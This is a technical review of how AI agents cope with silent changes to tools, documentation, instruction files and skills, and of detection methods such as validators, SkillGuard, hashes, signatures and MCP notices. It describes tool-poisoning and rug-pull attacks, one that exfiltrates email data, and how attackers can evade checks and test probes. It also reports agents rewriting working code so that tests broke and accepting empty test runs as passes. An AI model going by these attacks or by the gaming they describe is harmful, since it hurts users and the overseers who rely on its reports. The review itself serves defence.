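*Experience Rot* (2026) tests agents on a calendar, a task list and a mail program, each in two versions that differ in one detail. In some cases, that detail is the meaning of a number in a request, while the tool definition stays the same. Only the documentation explains the new meaning, and the agent has a tool for searching it. A request written for the old version gets the same confirmation as a correct one. The study compares agents whose experience comes from the old version with agents whose experience comes from the current one, and its subtitle gives the overall result, "Experienced Agents Fail Where Novices Succeed". Experience can therefore make a silent change more dangerous, since an agent that believes it knows a tool has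 less reason to search the documentation. In tests where the documents themselves are outdated, a search may also find the wrong rule.

### Repairing calls after interface drift

Agents do much better when a change makes their calls invalid. In *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift*, Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy (2026) made three kinds of change without changing what the tools do. They added outdated examples or promotional language to descriptions, renamed or reordered parameters, and added distractor tools with similar descriptions. They also presented a repair method.

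1. A validator, which is ordinary software and not a language model, compares the agent's call with the tool's schema. It checks the tool name, the required fields and the structure of the arguments.
2. If the call names no tool, the model chooses again from the current list.
3. If the call is invalid, the model receives it back with the specific errors and has one chance to correct it.

The main tests used Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, on 200 examples from BFCL and 300 from DICE-BENCH, a set of conversations that call for a tool. A "drift failure" in the table is a case that the model got right with the original interface and wrong after the changes.

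| | DICE-BENCH | BFCL |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after the changes | 71.7% | 58.0% |
| Accuracy after repair | 81.3% | 80.5% |
| Drift failures repaired | 19 of 22 | 33 of 45 |
| Drift failures visible to the validator | 20 of 22 | 45 of 45 |

Repair broke no calls that had been correct, and retrying without the error report gained only one or two points. The method triggered a repair for 16% of DICE-BENCH examples and 32% of BFCL examples, which increased the text the model processed by 33% and 47%, respectively.

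On DICE-BENCH, adding a distractor tool lowered accuracy the most, by 4.7 points, while changing the descriptions lowered it by 1.3 points and changing the parameters by 0.7. Larger redesigns can reduce performance far more. *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents* (2026) tested eleven models on up to 32 versions of the same set of tools, some of which merged tools or split one action into several calls. Success rates ranged from 0% to 97% depending only on the version.

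How much repair helps also depends on the model. On BFCL, repair raised Qwen3.5-35B-A3B's score from 63.5% to 84.5%, but Llama-4-Scout's only from 63.5% to 66.5%, because Llama-4-Scout often failed to name a tool even when prompted again. The changes lowered GPT-4o-mini's score by only 2.5 points, and repair recovered 2 of those. Stronger models may therefore need less repair, though GPT-4o-mini is far behind current models.

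### Why a valid call can still go wrong

The results of 20 of 22 and 45 of 45 do not carry over to silent changes. A silent change alters neither the call nor the schema, so the validator must return the same result as before. It caught nearly all the drift failures because Chattopadhyay and colleagues changed only the interface, and the model responded with incomplete or invalid calls. Among all wrong calls after the changes, including cases the model had already got wrong before, 22 of 85 on DICE-BENCH and 11 of 84 on BFCL were valid, so the validator missed them.

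A software update can change what a call does even though the call remains valid. Kim and Kang found that one test release of Microsoft's Azure server requests public network access if a call omits that setting, while the next release leaves it off. They also tested DBHub, a database server. In read-only mode, version 0.22.2 still carries out one call that changes data, while version 0.22.6 rejects it. After an upgrade, the agent gets an error it can read, but after a downgrade, the change goes through silently.

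An incomplete description can have a similar effect. *SilentProbe* (2026) describes a car-listing service whose documentation lists vehicle condition as "used or new", although the service also accepts a code for certified pre-owned cars. When users asked for certified cars, the models sent "used" in all 23 calls and received 21 plausible but wrong listings. A description that was complete when written would cause the same mistake if the service's owner later added the third category.

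Repair tends to correct the form of a tool call but not the values in it. In *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), a method for handling changed interfaces reduced wrong tool choices by 14 to 16 points and schema violations by about 9, but wrong values by less than 1. Changes that required the agent to convert a unit were the hardest.

Dip and colleagues found the same limit with nine public research databases. When they renamed one filter in the documentation, agents relying on that documentation reported a wrong count 89.8% of the time, because many of the databases ignore filters they do not recognize. Checking each parameter against the database's published list cut this to 21.0%. But when they gave agents the wrong date format for a valid parameter, the check did not help, and every answer was wrong.

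The check in their catalog experiment uses the results as well as the call. For any two conditions A and B, the counts should satisfy

N(A and B) + N(A and not B) = N(A).

One check is whether the counts of samples that do and do not meet a condition add up to the total. This can show that the software is not applying the condition consistently, but not that the condition has a new meaning. Suppose a catalog has 150 liver samples, of which 60 are frozen. If the software ignores the condition "frozen", it returns 150 for both frozen and non-frozen liver samples. These counts add up to 300, so the check fails. If the owner redefines "frozen" to include 20 chilled samples, the counts become 80 and 70, which still add up to 150, so the check passes.

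### Results for stronger models

Several of these models are well behind today's best, but newer ones show similar weaknesses. In a smaller test by Yang and colleagues, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 adopted about half of the plausible but wrong search results. Dip and colleagues ran their catalog test on three versions of GPT-5.6.

| Wrong answers | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-5.6 Luna |
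|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 89.4% | 62.3% | 59.0% |
| Warn the agent | 11.3% | 53.9% | 63.2% |
| Withhold the count | 0.0% | 0.2% | 1.4% |

Sol had the most wrong answers without a check and by far the fewest after a warning. It could apparently use evidence of a fault but rarely found such evidence on its own. The warnings also lowered the models' average accuracy from 92.1% to 71.8% when the catalog worked properly.

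*SWE-Shift* (2026) tested 17 systems, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, on programming tasks whose conditions change partway through. No system completed any task in which a tool or its access rules changed, or in which the agent had to replace outdated evidence before continuing. To complete the tasks with changed tools or access rules, an agent had to find the new interface and leave unrelated work undisturbed, so it could notice the change and still fail. The results therefore show that agents have difficulty handling such changes, but they don't measure how often agents miss them.

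Late-2026 models also tend to miss mistakes in their own work. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) gave ten coding agents, among them Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, chains of 20 requests on the same program. Once an agent had left a mistake in the code, it failed the next request about twice as often. Models asked to judge whether finished code was correct were right 53% of the time. Telling agents that a check had failed and giving them one chance to repair the work raised the share of completed chains from 51% to 59%. A programmer can test code against a written specification, unlike a tool whose meaning has changed, but here too the agents depended on someone else to point out the problem.

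## How can outdated documents and skill files be found before an agent follows them?

An agent can follow a document exactly and still go wrong if someone has changed the thing the document describes. *DocSync* (Badrinarayan and Parthasarathy, 2026) gives the example of a function that calculates how long a program should wait before retrying a failed request. Its description reads "Calculates backoff in seconds", where backoff is the length of the wait. A programmer changes the code to use milliseconds but doesn't update the description. An agent that wants a five-second wait still passes 5, so the program retries after five milliseconds. It may use up all its retries before the failed service has time to recover.

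A document can become outdated without any change to its text, so comparing texts or their hashes won't reveal the problem. A linter, a program that checks code for common mistakes, can confirm that every argument has a description but not that the description is true. A checker therefore needs other evidence, such as the code, a newer document or the live service.

The stale text may also be far from the change. Badrinarayan and Parthasarathy use the term "tutorial rot" for guides whose examples stop working after someone changes a function in another file. The programmer who makes the change may not know the guide exists.

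### Instruction files for coding agents

Developers often guide coding agents with an instruction file, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which the agent's software loads at the start of every session. In *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development*, Treude and Baltes (2026) looked for stale names in these files using a checker built for ordinary documentation. The checker collects the names of functions, files and scripts from the current instruction file, then searches for each name in both the project's current code and the code from when developers first added the instruction file. It counts a name as stale if the name appears only in the older code.

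Of 356 projects, 82 (23.0%) had at least one stale name, but only 230 of the 18,048 names (1.3%) were stale. One of the researchers inspected 50 of the 230 and judged 32 to be real errors. The check misses names that developers added to the file later, and it would miss the backoff function, whose name is still in the code.

Ghimire and Damian (2026), in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, checked 41,090 mentions of files and folders in 3,346 projects. About 5% pointed to something they could not find, but after reviewing samples by hand, they estimated that 2.2% were real errors. The figure for READMEs, the introductory pages that projects write for people, was 3.5%. Developers fixed 61% of the mentions that went stale, mostly in the same set of changes that moved the code.

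Rules about the code were less reliable. Ghimire and Damian examined 184 rules about which parts of a program may use which others. The code already broke 33 of them (18%) when they were written, and nearly all of those stayed broken. These 33 rules describe a design the team wanted, so they never went stale, and a checker that looks only for changes made after a rule was written would miss them.

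A low error rate can still matter when an agent reads the same file in every session. In *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026) took three stale instructions from active projects and had Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 fix 22 bugs. Each bug came with the instruction left stale, corrected or removed, for a total of 732 runs. The table shows how many runs used the outdated path.

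| Instruction | Left stale | Corrected | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command for running tests | 78 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 1 of 80 |
| Procedure for adding a component | 55 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 20 of 80 |
| Location of a file | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 |

The last row contains zeros because no task required that file. Correcting an instruction worked better than deleting it because, when Mehtiyev and colleagues deleted the procedure, agents sometimes guessed the old folder from the structure of the code.

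The agents fixed nearly every bug in all three conditions, so an evaluation that measured only success would have found no problem. But the stale command ran no tests, and the agents had combined it with another command that reported success. In 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs with the stale command, the first check of the repaired code was one of these empty test runs. In 21 of the 133 runs that used the outdated instruction, agents mentioned it in their final reply, and none corrected the file.

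Agents can do better if they know which source to trust. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) tested Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 5.5, and Codex CLI, running GPT-6 Sol, on 40 small projects built so that the instruction file specified one convention and the existing code used another. The agents followed the file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs. Codex CLI rewrote working code to match the file in 20 of 80 runs, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20 runs.

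Xu and Wu attribute this to agents receiving the file as an instruction and the code as tool output. Developers train models to give tool output lower priority so that hidden text in a web page cannot take control of them. Xu and Wu then added one sentence to the user's instructions, telling the agent to follow the code when the code and documentation disagree and to report every conflict. The share of choices that followed the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%, and both agents reported conflicts in all 160 runs.

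General instructions to be careful did little against silent tool failures, but here the agent could see both versions. The sentence also suited the experiment because the file was the outdated source in every project. If a team writes a new rule that its code does not yet follow, like the 33 broken rules above, an agent following the same sentence would continue the old practice.

### Why similarity search does not favor the current version

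Most other documents reach an agent by similarity search. If every vector has length 1, the cosine similarity of a query q and a passage p is the product q · p. A new version b therefore ranks above an old version a only if

q · (b − a) > 0.

Suppose a shop extends its refund period from 30 days to 60. The old and new passages differ in one number, so b − a is small. A customer who asks "How long do I have to return a coat?" mentions neither number, so nothing in the question moves q closer to b than to a. Which version ranks higher then depends on arbitrary details of how the encoder represents text. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) uses the same change from 30 to 60 days and describes the two versions' similarities to the query as nearly identical.

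Similarity search can also rank the wrong version higher. *VersionRAG* (Stuhlmann, Mathitharan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a component of the machine learning library PyTorch that gained a `bias` setting in version 2.1. When someone asks for the default value of `bias` in version 2.0, the correct answer is that the setting does not exist. The page for 2.0 never mentions it and ranks last of seven, below later pages that describe it in detail.

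In *HoH*, Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) used monthly copies of Wikipedia to measure the problem. They found facts that had changed between copies, wrote questions about them, and kept both the old and new articles in the search collection. The table shows how often a keyword search returned at least one document of each kind in its top five results.

| Ranking | Document with the current answer | Document with an outdated answer |
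|---|---|---|
| By match with the question | 87.1% | 88.4% |
| With a penalty for age | 70.2% | 49.5% |

The penalty removed many outdated documents, but it also pushed down current ones, probably because a page can stay correct for years without an edit.

The outdated passages then misled the models that read them. Llama 3.1 70B answered 93.0% of questions correctly when it received one current passage and two that were on topic but did not contain the answer. When an outdated passage replaced one of those two, correct answers fell to 81.1% and wrong ones rose from 4.3% to 14.1%. This happened even though the prompt included the current date, gave the date of each passage and told the model to prefer recent information.

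Listing the newest passage first raised correct answers to 88.4% for Llama 3.1 70B. The smaller Qwen 2.5 7B answered 41.4% correctly with that order, compared with 63.9% when the newest passage came last. These models date from 2024, and current ones may use the dates better. But the search results in the table do not depend on the model that reads them, so a better model would still receive the outdated pages.

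Filtering by version works much better than relying on similarity search to find the right one. Stuhlmann and colleagues wrote 869 questions about software documentation, most of which depended on the version. GPT-5.4 mini answered 40.5% correctly with an ordinary similarity search, and 85.5% when the system first identified the document and version each question concerned and searched only there.

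Their full system reached 94.4% by also storing the differences between consecutive versions. It needs these to answer questions such as "When did this feature first appear?", because the answer is often in no single document and has to be found by comparing a page that describes the feature with the previous version, which does not. On a second set of questions, about amended British laws, the full system scored 74.8% and ordinary search scored 24.5%.

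### Dates, validity periods and contradictions

The date of a document's last edit is a poor substitute for a version label. Fixing a spelling mistake in an obsolete policy can make the policy look new. Developers also maintain several versions of their software at once. Stuhlmann and colleagues note that Python 3.8.10 and 3.9.5 were released on the same day, and that the documentation for 3.6.15 is more recent than that for 3.8.10. An agent that picks the newest page could get instructions for the older software.

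A validity period is more precise. Each passage has a start date s and an end date e, and for a question about time t the system searches only passages with

s ≤ t < e.

If the 60-day refund rule applies to purchases from March 1, the 30-day rule ends on that date but stays in the collection. An agent handling a purchase from February can still find the rule that applied then. An age penalty would favor the new rule even for the February purchase.

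However, someone has to enter the end date, and nobody will do that for a change they have not noticed. A review date gives some protection, because the document expires unless a person confirms it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends that documents written for agents have an owner, an event that triggers a review and a condition for deletion. It also describes storing a summary with a hash of its source. If the source is edited, the hash no longer matches, which shows that the summary may be out of date.

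Another way to find stale documents is to look for disagreements among them. Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, recommends this for the records that agents keep about users and past work. Du also suggests preferring the newest record, noting each record's source so that a user's own statement outranks an agent's guess, and regularly clearing out old records. A contradiction check groups passages on the same subject and tests whether they can all be true. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* proposes running such a check on an agent's instructions before the agent starts work, so that it does not have to choose between conflicting instructions.

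A conflict between two passages is a reason to check them, but it doesn't show which one is right. Both may be right, if 30 days applies to sale items and 60 days to everything else. Documents can also agree and still be wrong, just as two agents can share an outdated belief. The sports desk's rule conflicted with X's help page but matched X's Data Dictionary, so a check would have found the conflict only if it used the help page.

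### SkillGuard and contracts

Skill files need a different approach because one file may mention dozens of packages, web addresses and settings, most of which can change without affecting the procedure. SkillGuard, a program presented in *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (Fan, Tian and colleagues, 2026), first identifies which mentions matter. It treats these as contracts, which are testable assumptions that must hold for the skill to work.

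1. SkillGuard extracts mentions of the environment. A set of text patterns finds items such as web addresses, version numbers and cloud regions, and a language model adds assumptions that have no fixed form, such as the expected format of a response.
2. The model decides which mentions are obligations. It labels a mention "operational" if the skill relies on it and "incidental" if it does not. Each record has the form c = (t, r, v, e), where t is the type of mention, r its role, v its value and e the passage it came from.
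3. SkillGuard checks only the operational records. If it has a list of known changes, it compares each value with the old values on the list. Otherwise it consults public evidence, such as a package catalog or the response from a web address.
4. It uses a failed contract to guide repair. A language model receives the skill, the failed record and, where available, the new value, and edits the skill accordingly.

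Suppose a skill for drawing charts contains these two lines:

```
# First written for chartkit 1.4
pip install chartkit==1.4
```

The first line is a comment, which the computer ignores. The second installs exactly version 1.4 of an imaginary package. If the package's owner withdraws that version, the installation fails, but the comment is still true. SkillGuard should store the two mentions as (version, incidental, 1.4, line 1) and (version, operational, 1.4, line 2), check only the second, and ask the model to change only that line. A probe that checks every version number would report both. If the second line were `pip install chartkit`, which installs the latest version, that probe would still report the comment, even though the skill might work.

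Determining a number's role requires understanding the text, not just checking where the number appears. Even a comment can contain a real obligation, such as "Charts come out blank in anything newer than 1.4". Fan and colleagues compared SkillGuard's labels for 200 mentions with labels from two people. Of the mentions SkillGuard labeled operational, 89.5% were operational, and it found 83.4% of all the operational mentions.

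### How well SkillGuard works

To test the program, Fan and colleagues built DriftBench, a set of 880 pairs that each combine a skill with a change or a control. It has 174 changes that a language model proposed, 107 real changes from package catalogs and release notes, and 599 controls that should not cause an alarm. The controls are 49 unchanged skills, 300 with new formatting, and 250 in which a value changes but the procedure still works.

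| Method | Changes found | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing old and new text | 30% | 0% |
| Probes without contracts | 30% | 40% |
| Scanner for outdated packages | 11% | 10% |
| Contracts from a single pass by a model | 45% | 0% |
| SkillGuard | 76% | 0% |

SkillGuard raised no false alarms in the 599 controls, so the upper end of the 95% interval for its false-alarm rate is 0.6%. For the 250 controls with changed values, which are the hardest, the upper end is 1.5%. Qwen3.6-Plus, the strongest of five language models, found 76% of the changes. The other four found between 24% and 62%.

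Two of these figures have weaker support than the size of the benchmark suggests. A breakdown by type of change lists 32 detections among 42 changes, or 76%, so the 76% figure seems to come from those 42 cases rather than all 281. Its 95% interval, 62% to 88%, fits a sample of that size.

The 40% false-alarm rate for probes without contracts is also hard to compare with SkillGuard's zero, because the probes must have been tested on a different mix of examples. Fan and colleagues report that 60% of the probes' alarms were correct. On the full benchmark, finding 30% of the 281 changes would give about 84 correct alarms, and a 40% false-alarm rate on the 599 controls would give about 240 wrong ones, so only 26% of the alarms would be correct.

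Fan and colleagues tested SkillGuard on 49 real skills without a list of known changes. Before running it, they determined that 22 of the skills were out of date. SkillGuard flagged 14 skills, 12 of them correctly, for a precision of 86%, and missed the other 10 outdated skills. With only 14 flagged skills, the 95% interval for the precision is about 60% to 96%. A later review judged the two false alarms, a redirected link and a broken one, to be real changes, but the researchers kept the original figure.

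Failed contracts also helped with repair. When a model was told only that a skill was stale, it made the right replacement in 2 of 20 cases (10%). It succeeded in 25 of 32 cases (78%) with a failed contract and in 12 of 20 (60%) with a plain description of the change. The difference between the contract and the description is not statistically significant, so most of the benefit may come from telling the model what changed, in either form.

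A repair counted as successful if the new value appeared in the skill and the old one was gone, and checking this did not require running the skill. This rule can also reject a good repair. In the chart example, "1.4" would remain in the comment, so the repair would fail if SkillGuard had recorded the old value as just "1.4".

DriftBench is a weak test of semantic drift. Its eight types of change are new web addresses, new versions, configuration changes, moves to a new programming interface, retired features, changed data formats, changed login methods and package updates. Most of these replace one value with another, so the outdated skill still contains the old value and SkillGuard finds it by matching text.

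A skill that calls `get_weather` and warns of ice when the reading is below 0 has no such text. After the switch to Fahrenheit, the tool's name, address and argument would all still pass. Changes to settings and data formats are the most likely to give an old name a new meaning. SkillGuard detected 6 of 9 settings changes and 3 of 5 data format changes. A contract could state that readings are in Celsius, but checking this would require a test call.

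*SkillOps* (2026) also gives skills contracts and records which skills depend on each other, which could help a maintainer find other skills affected by a failed contract. Its agent completed 79.5% of tasks in ALFWorld, a simulated household, 8.8 points more than the best alternative. That result measures how well the agent used its skills, not how many stale ones it found.

### Comparing documentation with code

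When the code is available, a checker can compare it with the documentation directly. DocSync, the system that Badrinarayan and Parthasarathy propose, does this each time a programmer edits the code.

1. It compares the old code with the new and stops if the edit cannot affect the documentation, for example if only the spacing changed.
2. It builds a syntax tree, a structured outline of the code, and extracts the names of functions and their arguments. It also retrieves related documentation.
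3. A language model receives this material with the new code and the old description, and drafts a new description.
4. A critic, which also uses a language model, compares the draft with the code. If it finds a mistake, its explanation goes into the next attempt.

The change to the backoff function would not alter the syntax tree's summary. The model would have to detect the new unit in the code itself, perhaps from a division by 1,000.

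The researchers tested DocSync with a small model, Phi-3 Mini, on 32 Python functions. Another language model rated the descriptions from 1 to 5. DocSync averaged 3.44, compared with 1.91 for CodeT5-base, an older code model, and 4.13 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The critic raised DocSync's average from 3.25 to 3.44, a small gain given that the 95% interval around 3.44 runs from 2.87 to 4.00.

We can learn little about stale documentation from these results, because Badrinarayan and Parthasarathy made each "stale" description by cutting a correct one down to its first sentence, which left it incomplete but not wrong. DocSync reproduced that sentence in 97% of cases, which it could do by copying its input. If the first sentence of a real description were outdated, as "Calculates backoff in seconds" might be, copying it would preserve the error. The model also received no earlier version of the code,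 so the test did not cover the first step.

Language models have the opposite problem: when asked to find mismatches, they raise too many alarms. *DocPrism* (Xu, Wahab and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 1,991 functions from 20 real projects. With ordinary prompts, Llama 3.1 70B flagged 90% to 97% of the functions and GPT-4.1 flagged 82% to 91%. Many of the alarms concerned details that the documentation left out, which is normal for a summary. Xu and colleagues then had the model sort each difference by type, and kept only contradictions and cases where the documentation described behavior that the code lacked. This cut the flagged share to 17%, and 63% of those alarms were correct. At least 11% of the functions therefore had an error in either the documentation or the code.

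*CASCADE* (Kiecker, Sparka and colleagues, 2026) reduces false alarms by running the code. A language model writes tests from the documentation alone, such as one that requests a wait of 5 and checks that it lasts five seconds. If the existing code fails a test, the model writes a new function from the same documentation, and CASCADE reports a mismatch only if the new function passes the test that the existing code failed. This guards against tests based on a misreading of the documentation. In projects written in Java, C# and Rust, CASCADE found 13 mismatches that nobody had reported, and developers have since fixed 10 of them. CASCADE needs code it can run, which users of remote tools rarely have.

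## What do version pins, hashes and signatures catch?

Version pins, hashes and signatures let users record what they approved and check that the agent is about to use the same thing. They reliably catch edits to a tool's text or package. They don't measure what the tool does, so all of them can miss a silent change on a remote server, whose code users can rarely run themselves.

### Hashing an approved definition

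A cryptographic hash function turns text of any length into a fixed-length fingerprint (256 bits for SHA-256), and changing even one letter produces a completely different fingerprint. Bharti recommended storing a hash with each review of a registry description. A client can similarly protect the whole definition of `get_weather` by storing its hash.

1. It requests the server's tool list and takes the whole definition of `get_weather`, including the description and schemas.
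2. It writes the definition in a standard form, for example with the fields in alphabetical order, so that a change of order alone does not raise an alarm.
3. It computes h₀ = H(definition). A person reviews the definition, and the client stores h₀ with the approval.
4. Before a later use, it fetches the definition again and computes h₁.
5. If h₁ = h₀, the call goes ahead. Otherwise the client blocks the tool, or shows a person the old and new texts and asks for approval again.

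The hash has to cover everything the model reads. *MCP-38*, a catalog of 38 threats to MCP systems (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), notes that the input schema can contain further descriptions that the model also reads. A hash of the main description alone would miss edits to those.

The client also needs a fresh copy in step 4. If it hashes a saved copy, it compares the old text with itself and always finds a match. Adding a tool with a similar description leaves the hash of `get_weather` unchanged, even though the agent may call the new tool instead. A hash of the whole list would detect the new tool, but it would also raise an alarm every time any tool is added.

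### Pinning a version

A version pin restricts an installer to one exact release of a package, like `chartkit==1.4` in the earlier skill file. Someone reviews that release and writes its number in the configuration. The installer then does not install newer releases until someone reviews one and changes the pin.

A version number is a label that the publisher chooses, so a careful team also records a hash of the package and has the installer check the package against it. *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (Aun, Alhartomi et al., 2026) defines a release as one exact combination of manifest, code and dependencies, identified by its hash. Pinning all three prevents changes to the description, the schema and the local code, rather than detecting them.

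However, a pin also preserves old mistakes, such as the security flaw in the older Git server described earlier. A user also cannot pin the code on a remote server, because the server's owner decides what runs. Even a pinned local package may pass every request to such a server.

### Signing definitions and servers

A digital signature shows who approved a text. The publisher computes the signature with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. If someone else alters the text, the check fails.

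MCP does not require signatures on tool definitions. Bhatt, Narajala and Habler (2025), in *ETDI*, propose adding them, along with a version number and a list of the permissions a tool needs. Their client would work in this order:

1. It checks the publisher's signature and rejects the tool if the signature is invalid.
2. It looks for an earlier approval of the same tool. If there is none, it asks the user.
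3. If the version number is the same as before, it compares hashes. A different hash means that someone changed the definition without giving it a new version, so the client logs possible tampering and asks again.
4. If the version is newer, it asks the user to approve it. If the version is older, it logs a warning and applies the client's own policy.

Bhatt and colleagues also suggest signing a hash of the tool's API contract, a formal description of the requests and responses its underlying service supports. If the owner changes the contract's temperature unit from Celsius to Fahrenheit, the hash changes and the client asks again. But the hash stays the same if the owner changes only the code.

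In the paper's example attack, a provider changes the code behind a wallpaper tool so that it searches the user's documents, while the tool still identifies itself as version 1.0. Comparing definitions would not reveal this change, although limiting the tool's permissions could stop it from reading the documents. The paper reports no tests of how much the scheme detects. It lists drawbacks, including key management, slower calls and more approval requests. Both publishers and clients would also have to adopt the scheme.

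*A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (2026) puts more into the signed record for a tool t:

TAR(t) = Sign(H(def(t)) ‖ version(t) ‖ timestamp ‖ deps(t)).

In this record, def(t) is the tool's definition and deps(t) is a hash of the packages the tool depends on. Before each call, the client checks the signature, the definition's hash and the dependencies, and confirms that the version has not gone backward. These checks can reveal a changed dependency, but the record contains no hash of the tool's own code. The client also can't confirm which packages a remote server actually runs.

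Attested admission checks the server instead of the definition. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, 2026) describes a system in which a server publishes a small signed document that states the server's identity and can list the hosts it may run on. Before the first call, the client verifies the signature against a key that its operator chose in advance and checks the server's host against the list. It then allows calls only to tools whose names the operator has approved.

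In Metere's tests, a language model produced 27,025 different disguised tool names and 14,378 forged documents, and the system rejected all of them. This is good evidence that the checks on names and signatures work, but it shows little about whether the system detects drift. The signed document has no hash of the tool definitions, so an approved tool can change its description or behavior and keep its approval. Metere leaves such changes to a separate monitor.

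### Which changes each control catches

The table assumes that the client applies each control correctly. "Prevented" means that the agent keeps using the approved release.

| What changed | Hash of the definition | Pinned local package | Signed definition (ETDI) | Attested admission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description | Detected | Prevented | Detected | Missed |
| Schema | Detected | Prevented | Detected | Missed |
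| Host of a remote server | Missed | Not covered | Missed | Detected if the document lists hosts |
| Code behind the same text | Missed | Prevented if the code runs locally | Missed unless the signed contract also changes | Missed |
| Data behind the same code | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |

The case in the last row can affect even a team that has pinned everything. Suppose a local weather package passes on numbers from a national weather office, and the office switches its feed to Fahrenheit. The package's code, text and hash are unchanged, but its readings now mean something else.

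Hashes can also raise false alarms. If the owner of `get_weather` corrects "curent weather" to "current weather", the hash changes and the client blocks a tool that works as it did before. A definition hash flags every edit to the text and nothing else, so it misses changes in meaning that leave the text the same, such as the switch to Fahrenheit. The registry studies counted edits but did not classify them by whether the meaning changed, so we cannot use them to calculate the rate of false alarms or misses.

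People who receive many pointless requests from false alarms may start approving all of them. Shen and colleagues list this "consent fatigue" as a threat. A language model could compare the two versions and let harmless edits through, but the new text may contain instructions written to mislead the model. The agent should not see the new text until the comparison is finished.

### How MCP announces changes

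MCP offers notices of changes, but the client has to request them and do the checking. Model Context Protocol's *Subscriptions* (2026) describes the rules that took effect in July. A client opens a notification stream and specifies which types of notice to receive, and the server must not send any others. A client that doesn't request notices about tools therefore gets none when they change.

The notice does not describe the change. The Model Context Protocol's *subscriptions* page for Python programmers summarizes it as "this changed, refetch if you care". According to the protocol's documentation for the C# library, notices cover tools that the server adds, removes or modifies. To find out which of these happened, the client must request the list again and compare it with the old one. It should also do this after a lost connection, since it may have missed a notice.

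A subscription also limits how long an agent acts on a cached list that the server has replaced. According to Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026), a notice makes the cached list stale immediately, while a client without a subscription may keep using it until the server's suggested period ends. If a later fetch fails, the rules allow the client to keep using the expired list.

According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), every request now carries the protocol version, and servers should identify themselves in each result. That identification could reveal a new release of the server if its owner updates the version number. The protocol's own features now remain for at least twelve months after they are deprecated, but this policy does not cover the tools that server owners offer.

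In the Model Context Protocol specification, a tool definition has no field for a version or a hash, so the client has to check for changes itself. The security advice covers confirming sensitive operations with the user, validating results and logging calls, but not comparing a definition with the one the user approved. The specification also allows the tool list to vary with the caller's permissions. A reviewer who logs in with a different account may approve a different list from the one the agent receives, so the check should use the agent's own credentials.

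Some clients have not acted on the notices. A user reported on Cursor's forum that the command-line version of Cursor, a coding agent, did not fetch a changed tool list until the session restarted, and that Claude Code did the same. Another user replied that the specification seemed to imply a new fetch without requiring one. The discussion concerns the protocol's November 2025 version, and both products may have changed since. An agent using such a client gets no sign of a change until the next session, even if the owner has described it openly.

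The new rules also do not apply everywhere yet. In November 2026, Wang and colleagues found that 72.9% of the remote servers whose protocol version they could observe responded only to the older protocol. A client has to support both protocols to reach most servers.

### Tool poisoning and rug pulls

Shen and colleagues use the term "tool poisoning" for a tool description that an attacker has written or altered to mislead the model, for example into sending private data to the wrong place. Bhatt and colleagues use it more broadly for a malicious tool that imitates a trusted one. If the harmful text is already there when a person approves the tool, a hash will only show that the text hasn't changed since.

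In a rug pull, a tool becomes harmful after it is approved. *TrustShiftProbe* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) cites postmark-mcp, a package for sending email. It had a clean record over fifteen releases before a 2025 update began sending message data to an unauthorized address.

A client pinned to one of the first fifteen releases would have avoided the harmful code, while one that installed updates automatically would have received it. A definition hash would have helped only if the update also changed the tool's text. A valid signature would have shown only that the update came from the usual publisher.

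In a weakness called MCPoison, coding agents kept treating a configuration as approved after someone had changed the program it would run. The client could read the changed text, so comparing a hash of the configuration before each run would have caught the change.

### Does an attack need different detection?

An attack and an accident can produce the same change, so the same evidence can reveal both. If `get_weather` starts returning wrong temperatures, comparing them with a reliable thermometer will show the error whether or not the owner intended it.

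An attacker can choose a change that avoids the check. If clients compare tool definitions, the attacker can change the code and leave the definition alone. If clients test a tool before approving it, the attacker can wait until the test is over. An attacker can also evade test calls such as ProbeID's if the server can recognize them. An honest owner has no reason to evade checks, and often publishes a new version number and release notes. Checks may therefore catch a much smaller share of attacks than their measured detection rates on accidental changes suggest.

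A developer can update the agent's instructions and carry on after an accidental change, but after an attack they need to cut off the tool and find out what data it took. Since some attacks will get past any detector, limits on which files and addresses a tool can reach matter more when the tool's owner may be hostile.

### Monitoring behavior over time

A monitor can look for silent changes by comparing a tool's recent behavior with its past behavior. *MCPShield* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines this comparison with two earlier checks.

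1. Before the agent uses a server, MCPShield makes mock calls based on the tool descriptions, without real user data. A language model judges each response, and MCPShield rejects the server if too many fail.
2. During real calls, it runs the server in a restricted environment and records which files and network addresses it uses. It blocks anything outside the permitted set.
3. After enough calls to form a baseline, it regularly compares the baseline with a recent group of calls. A language model decides whether the behavior has drifted.

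In tests with six models and 76 malicious servers, agents resisted an average of 10.05% of attacks without MCPShield and 95.30% with it. The 16 rug pulls always succeeded against unprotected agents. With MCPShield, agents stopped between 78.5% and 97.5% of them, depending on the model.

Most of this protection came from checks that do not depend on a tool's history. Averaged over the six models, the mock calls stopped about 25% of rug pulls and the restricted environment 47%. Comparison over time stopped another 18%, roughly two-thirds of the 28% that had passed the other two checks.

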